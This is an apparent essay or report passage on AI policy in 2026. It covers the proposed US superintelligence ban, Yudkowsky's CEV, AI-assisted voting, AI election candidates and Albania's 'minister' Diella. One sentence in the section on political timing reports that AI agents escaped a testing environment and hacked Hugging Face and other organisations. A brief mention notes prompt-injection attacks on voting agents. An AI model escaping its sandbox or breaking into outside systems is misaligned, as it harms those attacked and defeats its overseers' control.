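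Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

The sponsors took less of a risk, because Sanders does not face voters again until 2030 and Casar represents a safely Democratic district. So does Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original backer of the House bill. She wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". Both versions of the bill went to committees, and Congress did not act on them before the November elections. Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

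Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in November, but this is weak evidence that voters wanted the ban. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% Republicans and 39% neither. Landes also reports that about 33 of 45 local measures on data centres passed in restrictive form, but the main worries behind them were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Even with a Democratic majority, Sanders would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to enact the ban.

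### The case against slowing down

Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Shortly before the accord, he said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", and he vowed at the end of September never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (2026). His administration's Executive Order 14409 rejects regulation the administration considers overly burdensome and rules out mandatory licences for new models, but it also includes measures against national security risks.

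His main argument is that China would gain an advantage if the United States slowed down. This is a serious objection to the Sanders bill, since Congress can't stop Chinese laboratories. If superintelligence would give its owner a lasting military advantage, a ban in one country might only change who builds it first. The bill's supporters need other governments to agree and some way to check that they comply.

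The argument for building superintelligence first is weaker if nobody can control it, because being first would then be no advantage. The argument also assumes that a rival would keep racing even if the United States stopped. Neither side can prove its case in advance, which may be why each argues mainly from the danger it fears most.

Opponents also point to the harm a delay would do. AIPI, which favours regulation, fairly summarises their argument that AI is already speeding up drug discovery, widening access to legal and medical expertise, and letting small businesses take on work that once required a large company. A pause would postpone further gains, and some patients would die waiting for drugs that faster research could have produced. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is tiny could reasonably conclude that a pause would do more harm than good.

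A government powerful enough to enforce a ban could also abuse that power. Sanders's proposed department could inspect models before release and order companies to disconnect or disable them. OpenAI argues that commercial competition gives users more choice and prevents concentration of power, but Sanders says AI already gives a handful of companies too much power.

Most Americans do not seem persuaded by Trump. In a poll reported by the Los Angeles Times (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), 67% disapproved of his handling of AI, and slightly fewer than half considered competition with China a high priority for AI policy. Many of those who disapproved may just dislike him, so that 67% may overstate how much support he lost by refusing to slow AI development. Republicans put more weight than Democrats on competing with China, so citing it may even gain him support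 among his own voters.

### Why politicians and companies moved when they did

Most public support for limits came before the incidents involving AI agents, so those incidents cannot explain it. In June 2026, AIPI found 82% opposition to building uncontrolled smarter-than-human AI. In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Agents from major companies also breached other businesses, research institutions and government agencies that year. The timing of these incidents fits the companies' proposals and the Sanders bill much better. The incidents gave people who already wanted limits a concrete problem to point to, which is how Kingdon thought ideas usually reach a government's agenda.

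Incidents might also make voters care more about the issue without changing which side they are on. In a discussion published by The Argument, the pollster Lakshya Jain compared this to abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. Opposing limits on AI might likewise hurt a politician little until something goes badly wrong.

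Endorsements from company leaders probably helped too, because a senator who warns about superintelligence is harder to dismiss as a crank when the people building it say similar things. But Amodei's essay can't fully explain the bill, which Sanders introduced only 11 days later. A bill that creates a department probably took longer to draft, and Sanders had proposed a moratorium on new data centres earlier in the year. He also spoke on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation mentioned in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

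Donors have funded political groups on both sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, which opposes strict rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Demands for limits have persisted even though opponents of strict rules had more money early on. Spending may still have changed what individual candidates said, but nobody has measured its effect on support for limits.

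A more cynical explanation is that limits serve the companies' own interests. A cautious company loses ground to reckless rivals unless the same rules bind everyone, and OpenAI gives this as a reason for common standards. Rules can also protect large companies from newcomers who can't afford to comply. These motives would explain why OpenAI wants limits that can rise over time while Sanders wants a permanent ban. But they don't show that the companies' fears are insincere, since a company that really feared superintelligence would also want rules that bind its competitors.

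### How far the window has moved

The demand that nobody build superintelligence until people can control it should be judged separately from the demand that nobody ever build it. The table applies the signs of movement from the previous section to each.

| Sign | Not until people can control it | Never |
|---|---|---|
| Who supports it | The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic favour versions of it, as do prominent figures on the left and right | A few progressive members of Congress and some AI company employees |
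| What it costs them | Companies have delayed some work, partly because of security incidents | Little so far, since none of the three best-known sponsors is in a close race |
| How opponents respond | Trump rejects "brakes" but backs a voluntary accord | OpenAI proposes limits that can rise |
| Whether bills follow | Lawmakers in both parties have proposed AI rules, but Congress has passed little | Both versions of the Sanders–Casar bill are in committee |
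| Whether budgets follow | A federal office tests advanced models, but a future president could close it | The proposed department does not exist |

The conditional demand is now inside the Overton window. Opposing it outright has become awkward enough that President Trump, who calls the warnings a hoax, still held a signing ceremony for safety promises. Politicians in Michigan similarly found it harder to argue against home schooling. But Trump has kept mandatory limits out of federal policy, so the demand has had more effect on what people can acceptably say than on companies' obligations.

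The proposal for a permanent ban has moved from petitions into a bill, but it remains near the edge of mainstream politics. Only about a fifth of AIPI's respondents preferred a ban, even a temporary one, to mandatory standards, and 30% of those in the Future of Life Institute's poll opposed ever allowing superhuman AI. The proposed ban may increase support for the conditional demand by making it look moderate, as extreme policies did for milder ones in the experiments, though nobody has tested this for AI.

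The new Congress should provide better evidence. If Democratic leaders give the Sanders bill a hearing and members in competitive districts support it, the ban will have passed its hardest test so far. If they replace it with mandatory testing and proof of control, they will be closer to what most voters chose in June 2026.

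## How far proposals for decision-making by AI have moved

A few writers tried to work out how a superintelligence could decide on humanity's behalf long before campaigners drafted bills against superintelligence. The most detailed plan came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who now opposes building one. In 2025 he co-wrote a book arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

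### Acting on what people would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to all of humanity. An AI would do roughly the following:

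1. Model each person's mind and predict what that person would want with more knowledge and more time to think.
2. Allow for the kind of person each one wishes to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the killing is not part of Fred's volition.
3. Predict how people's views would change as they lived and argued with each other.
4. Look for strong agreement among the results. This differs from a majority vote, because a weak, confused preference among 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing something about.
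5. Act on that agreement. If the predictions are too scattered, leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down.

Under CEV, the AI might not stay in charge for long. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure, and the people in the AI's model might prefer a constitution, a legislature or no AI at all. He changed his mind about step 4 within two days of writing it, because requiring so much agreement could make the programmers' first design too hard to replace.

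His best argument for CEV comes from moral history. Racial segregation on American buses was still within living memory when he wrote, and he expects later generations to find some of today's normal practices just as shocking. A programmer who gave a superintelligence a fixed list of moral principles would make the mistakes of her own time permanent. CEV would also give her no more say than anyone else. Tarleton (2010), in a paper also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, adds that programming in any single moral theory raises philosophical difficulties that CEV might avoid.

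The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) entry lists two main problems: CEV is extremely hard to build, and human values may not converge. With more knowledge and time, a devout Catholic and a committed atheist might each become more certain of their own beliefs. The result could also depend on the order in which the AI assumed they would hear the arguments, which somebody would have to choose.

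CEV also faces a political objection. Yudkowsky says that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI, but people living under CEV would be in much the same position as Fred. If they objected to a decision, the AI would judge whether they would still object after more thought. Living people would therefore have handed control to the AI, because the only guaranteed veto would belong to predicted versions of themselves.

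### Letting AI work out the values

Nick Bostrom called this family of ideas "indirect normativity" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI's makers would give it a method for finding the values it should follow, instead of choosing those values themselves. CEV is one such method. Another is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and leave it to discover what that is.

That second instruction could end badly for humans even if the AI got the answer right. If pleasure were all that mattered morally, the best act might be to replace people with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure. Bostrom therefore also considers a milder version, in which the AI would first work out which actions are morally permissible, then choose the one that humanity's extrapolated volition would favour.

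The argument for all of these methods is that a superintelligence would probably be right more often than people. Someone who accepts this has a reason to defer to it on ethics, as patients defer to a surgeon on anatomy. But a surgeon can be judged by whether patients recover, and nobody has a comparable test for a moral conclusion. Bostrom suggests that humans could review the AI's conclusions before it acts, which would bring the plan closer to assistance. The reviewers would still have to approve or reject conclusions that they built the AI to reach because they couldn't reach them on their own.

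### Software that votes for its owner

In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo made a more modest proposal, which does not require superintelligence. In his "augmented democracy", each citizen would have a personal AI agent and would train it by answering questions and giving it access to data they chose. The agent would go through the bills before parliament, predict how the citizen would vote, and either ask for confirmation or vote directly. If citizens could correct or dismiss their agents, this would be delegation, though to millions of separate agents.

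Parties offer policies in bundles, so a voter who likes a party's tax plans but dislikes its schools policy has to take both. Personal agents are appealing because they could let people choose each policy separately without having to study hundreds of bills, which few have time to do.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, which Hidalgo co-wrote, reports a test of whether language models can predict people's policy preferences. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of policies from a list of 67, taken from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on some of the choices and had them predict the rest. The models predicted people's choices more accurately than a rule under which left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's. Adding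 the models' predictions to a small random sample of participants also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

This supports the claim that people's views don't come in party bundles. It is weaker support for letting software vote, because the rule was easy to outperform when hardly anyone agrees with every line of a party programme. Choosing between two short proposals is also much easier than deciding on a bill with costs, exceptions and amendments.

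The main objection is that people are supposed to hear the arguments before they vote. An agent trained on last year's answers votes according to the views its owner held then, and the owner may never hear the speech that would have changed her mind. Security is also a problem. The dissertation's third part examines attacks in which someone hides instructions in the text that an AI reads, to amplify some opinions or suppress others. If most agents ran on the same model, one successful attack could change millions of votes, whereas a lobbyist who wants to corrupt a parliament has to win over its members one at a time.

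### AI on the ballot

Several people have tried to put an AI up for election. All of the following attempts involved narrow software or chatbots, far from superintelligence.

| Place and year | What the campaign promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tama, Tokyo, 2018 | Michihito Matsuda would use AI to set the budget and assess petitions | Third place in the mayoral race, with about 4,000 votes |
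| New Zealand, from 2017 | SAM, Nick Gerritsen's chatbot, would learn voters' views and run in 2020 | It never reached a ballot |
| Brighton, UK, 2024 | Steve Endacott would vote in Parliament as "AI Steve" and its users decided | Last place, with 179 votes |
| Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 | Victor Miller would let a chatbot called VIC make all the mayor's decisions | About 3% of the primary vote |

None of these systems held any authority. Miller promised to give his the most, but he would only have been delegating, since he could have stopped following VIC at any time. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified elector may run for office, and OpenAI cut off Miller's chatbot for breaking the company's rules on political campaigning. Local officials let Miller stand. In Britain, Endacott would have been the MP regardless of the name on the ballot paper. Election law in these places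 already required a human candidate, so it did not need new rules for AI.

The votes are poor evidence about public opinion, since novelty candidates without a party rarely do well. Two Japanese parties offer a suggestive comparison, because the one that has won seats uses AI to assist its members rather than lead them. In September 2025 the Path to Rebirth, a small party that had just lost every seat it contested, said it would make an AI its leader, with a doctoral student as its nominal head. Team Mirai, founded by the AI engineer Takahiro Anno, uses AI to collect and sort voters' ideas, but its human members decide. It won a seat in the upper house in July 2025 and 11 in the lower house the following February.

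### Albania's minister for public tenders

Albania went further than any of these candidates, at least in name. Diella began in early 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet who would oversee all public procurement, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Corruption in public contracts is one obstacle to Albania joining the European Union, and Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

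He gave two different accounts of Diella's powers. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* relays his account that Diella would manage and award every public tender, which is delegation. But Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* quotes him as denying that Diella would govern or make final decisions and saying it would only process data quickly, which is assistance. Channels TV's *'I'm Not Here To Replace People,' Albania's AI Minister Speaks To Parliament* reports that the avatar also described its role as assistance in a video shown to parliament, saying it was "not here to replace people, but to help them".

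A year later, there was little sign that Diella was doing either job. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) describes an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, which found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of Albania's procurement agency told the network that the project was in development and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Diella has no staff, building or budget of its own.

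The public reaction was mixed from the start. Reporter.gr quotes social media users who predicted that in Albania even Diella would become corrupt. Prosecutors then accused officials at the agency that built and runs Diella of rigging tenders in return for bribes, and the agency's director was placed under house arrest. There is no sign that anyone used Diella in the alleged scheme, but the case shows why an AI that can't take bribes or favor relatives is not enough to keep a tender honest, since people still write its instructions and choose its data.

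Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar Diella uses, is suing the government for €1 million. She says she agreed to be a website assistant and learned from television that the avatar had been made a minister. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that the government calls the claim baseless. In the same month, Diella received an innovation award at a summit in Dubai.

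The opposition challenged the appointment itself in the Constitutional Court. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected a request by 39 lawmakers to annul the decrees behind it, and the decrees remain in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). The court held that it could not review decrees of this kind and that the lawmakers lacked standing, so it did not approve the idea of an AI minister.

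The Constitutional Court published its reasons a month later, and they left Diella with a title but no powers. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court called Diella a software platform without legal personality and found that nobody had appointed it to the cabinet. The court wrote that AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers, and that responsibility always stays with the official or body that holds the power by law. Two judges would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

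Diella is still used for publicity. 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci"- Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri* (2026) describes a video message in which the avatar presents a procurement reform. The evidence supports placing Diella no higher than assistance on the scale from assistance to handover, and much of that assistance is still only planned.

### Drafting laws and asking for a second opinion

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to help write new laws and suggest changes to existing ones. The system would link laws to court rulings and public services so that officials could see the laws' effects. The government expects to make laws up to 70% faster. It also announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026.

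In both roles, AI assists rulers and ministers, who keep the final decision. Outside researchers warned that language models make things up and that the Emirates seemed to want AI as a kind of co-legislator. The drafting plan could matter more than Diella, since whoever writes the first draft of a law decides what everyone else argues about. Voters had no election at which to judge the plan. Only half of the Emirates' federal assembly is elected, by voters the rulers select, and its role is mostly advisory. The speed target is a forecast, and it doesn't show that the laws will be better.

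In Sweden, a more limited use of AI caused a bigger row. Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told a business newspaper in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and a French chatbot for a second opinion, such as what others had done or whether to think the complete opposite. Critics worried about security and about a leader absorbing the views of the companies behind the chatbots. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," said Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University. Kristersson's spokesman replied that the prime minister shared no sensitive information. Kristersson still made every decision himself, so this too was assistance, and a weak form of it. Yet experts and newspapers criticized him more for this than they ever had for consulting human advisers, which suggests that even taking advice from AI did some political harm in 2025.

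### What the heads of AI companies have said

Executives have talked about AI running companies more readily than about AI running countries. In an interview published in November 2025, Sam Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen "shame on me" if OpenAI did not become the first big company with an AI chief executive. An AI chief executive would hold delegated power, because a board could dismiss it. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person.

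Altman has been more worried about AI's role in government. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, he said he feared a future in which an American president could do no better than follow ChatGPT's recommendations without really understanding them. He also feared that an enemy could misuse AI and that people could lose control of it.

Elon Musk said in November 2025 that AI rather than humans would be in charge in the long term, and that people should therefore make sure it is friendly. He was predicting a handover rather than asking for one. By late 2026 the leaders who spoke about it most directly, among them Amodei, Wang and Altman, were against it. They have commercial reasons to say so, since a company that openly planned to replace governments would attract regulators. But voters and lawmakers can hold them to their statements.

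### Decisions reserved for people

Governments have begun to list decisions that AI may not make alone. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. These are political promises with no inspections. They also do not rule out AI in early-warning systems, where a president might have a few minutes to judge whether a computer's report of an attack is real.

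In 2026, California restricted AI's role in a more ordinary decision by banning employers from firing workers by AI alone. The governor had vetoed a bill with a similar rule the year before. The European Union has had a broader rule since 2018. Its data protection law gives people a right not to face fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorized by law.

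All such rules raise the question of how much a human has to do. If a manager clicks "approve" on 300 dismissals in an afternoon, a person has technically made each decision. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about credit scores. The German company Schufa calculated the scores, and banks decided whom to lend to. The court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

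### How advice could become rule

People may start leaving decisions to AI without anyone proposing it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines "AI delegation" as basing an important decision on an AI's answer with little checking, comparison or thought. By this definition, an official can delegate a decision while keeping full legal power over it.

She might have good reasons at every step. Suppose an official who judges benefit claims gets 10% of them wrong, her AI adviser gets 1% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. On yes/no questions, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

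0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.108.

The AI is wrong and the official right in 0.9% of all cases, which is one twelfth of their disagreements. If she overruled the AI whenever they disagreed, she would be wrong 11 times out of 12. She will probably notice this and stop. After a few years without practice, she may get worse at judging claims, which strengthens the case for following the AI. Her ministry then has little reason to train a successor who can do the work without the AI.

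The same thing could happen to citizens who ask a chatbot how to vote. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that human advisers make different mistakes, many of which cancel out, but if most people consult the same few models, the mistakes will be in the same direction. People might also pick up the values a company trained into its model while thinking they were getting neutral information.

From 2014, Poland's job centres used a simple scoring program, well short of modern AI, to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different help. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. Some clerks may have agreed with the program, and others had little time or feared having to justify a change, so the figure doesn't show that they deferred out of habit. Whatever their reasons, people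 nearly always stayed in the group the program chose. Poland scrapped the system in 2019 after its constitutional court ruled against the legal basis for it.

Experimental results are less alarming. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because an algorithm had recently played a part in a national scandal over false accusations of benefit fraud. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also cite research showing that some people follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm, while others abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. They acknowledge that most studies of chatbot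 use measure people's intentions or self-reports, so nobody yet knows how common deference actually is.

People may be less likely to hand long-run decisions to AI out of habit than decisions on benefit claims. An official might see 50 claims a day, while a country rewrites its constitution perhaps once a century, with months of public argument. That is too rare to form a habit, and no AI adviser would have a record of successful constitutions. The greater risk is probably indirect. For instance, an assembly used to AI drafts might debate only the options they contain.

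Governments could cheaply measure how carefully officials review AI advice. They could publish how often officials overrule the advice and how long they spend on each case. They could also insert a few deliberate errors, as airport security managers insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans, and count how many the officials catch. If a ministry's staff caught almost none, it would have good reason to think that its human oversight had become a formality.

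### Where the window stands

The signs of movement that distinguish a conditional limit on superintelligence from a permanent ban can also distinguish between uses of AI in government. Using AI to assist human decision-makers is inside the Overton window. Party leaders do it openly, the Emirates have set up an office for it, and Team Mirai has won seats with it. Kristersson's experience suggests that it still does leaders some political harm where voters expect them to do their own thinking.

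So far, delegation has entered politics mostly as a symbol. Rama won attention and an award by promising it, but he gave Diella no power that a court could identify, and he soon described its job as data processing. The candidates who promised to obey an AI lost badly. In Albania and Wyoming, politicians opposed these plans with legal arguments rather than simply ridiculing them, so opponents have started to treat delegation as a real possibility. More delegation probably happens in offices that process claims and permits, where the public doesn't see it and no politician has to defend it.

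People in the AI industry debate handover to a superintelligence, but the idea is still far outside the Overton window for politicians. No government or major party has proposed it, and no parliament has considered a bill for it. Amodei, Wang and others now object to it in detail, whereas in 2004 Yudkowsky's plan interested few people outside a small online community. But because executives are arguing against handover, it is easier for a politician to oppose it than to support it.

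If a government passed a law giving an AI's decision legal force without a human signature, and then won re-election, that would be stronger evidence that these proposals have advanced. Such a law would be difficult to defend in Albania because, under the court's reasoning, a human office holder must answer for whatever the AI does.
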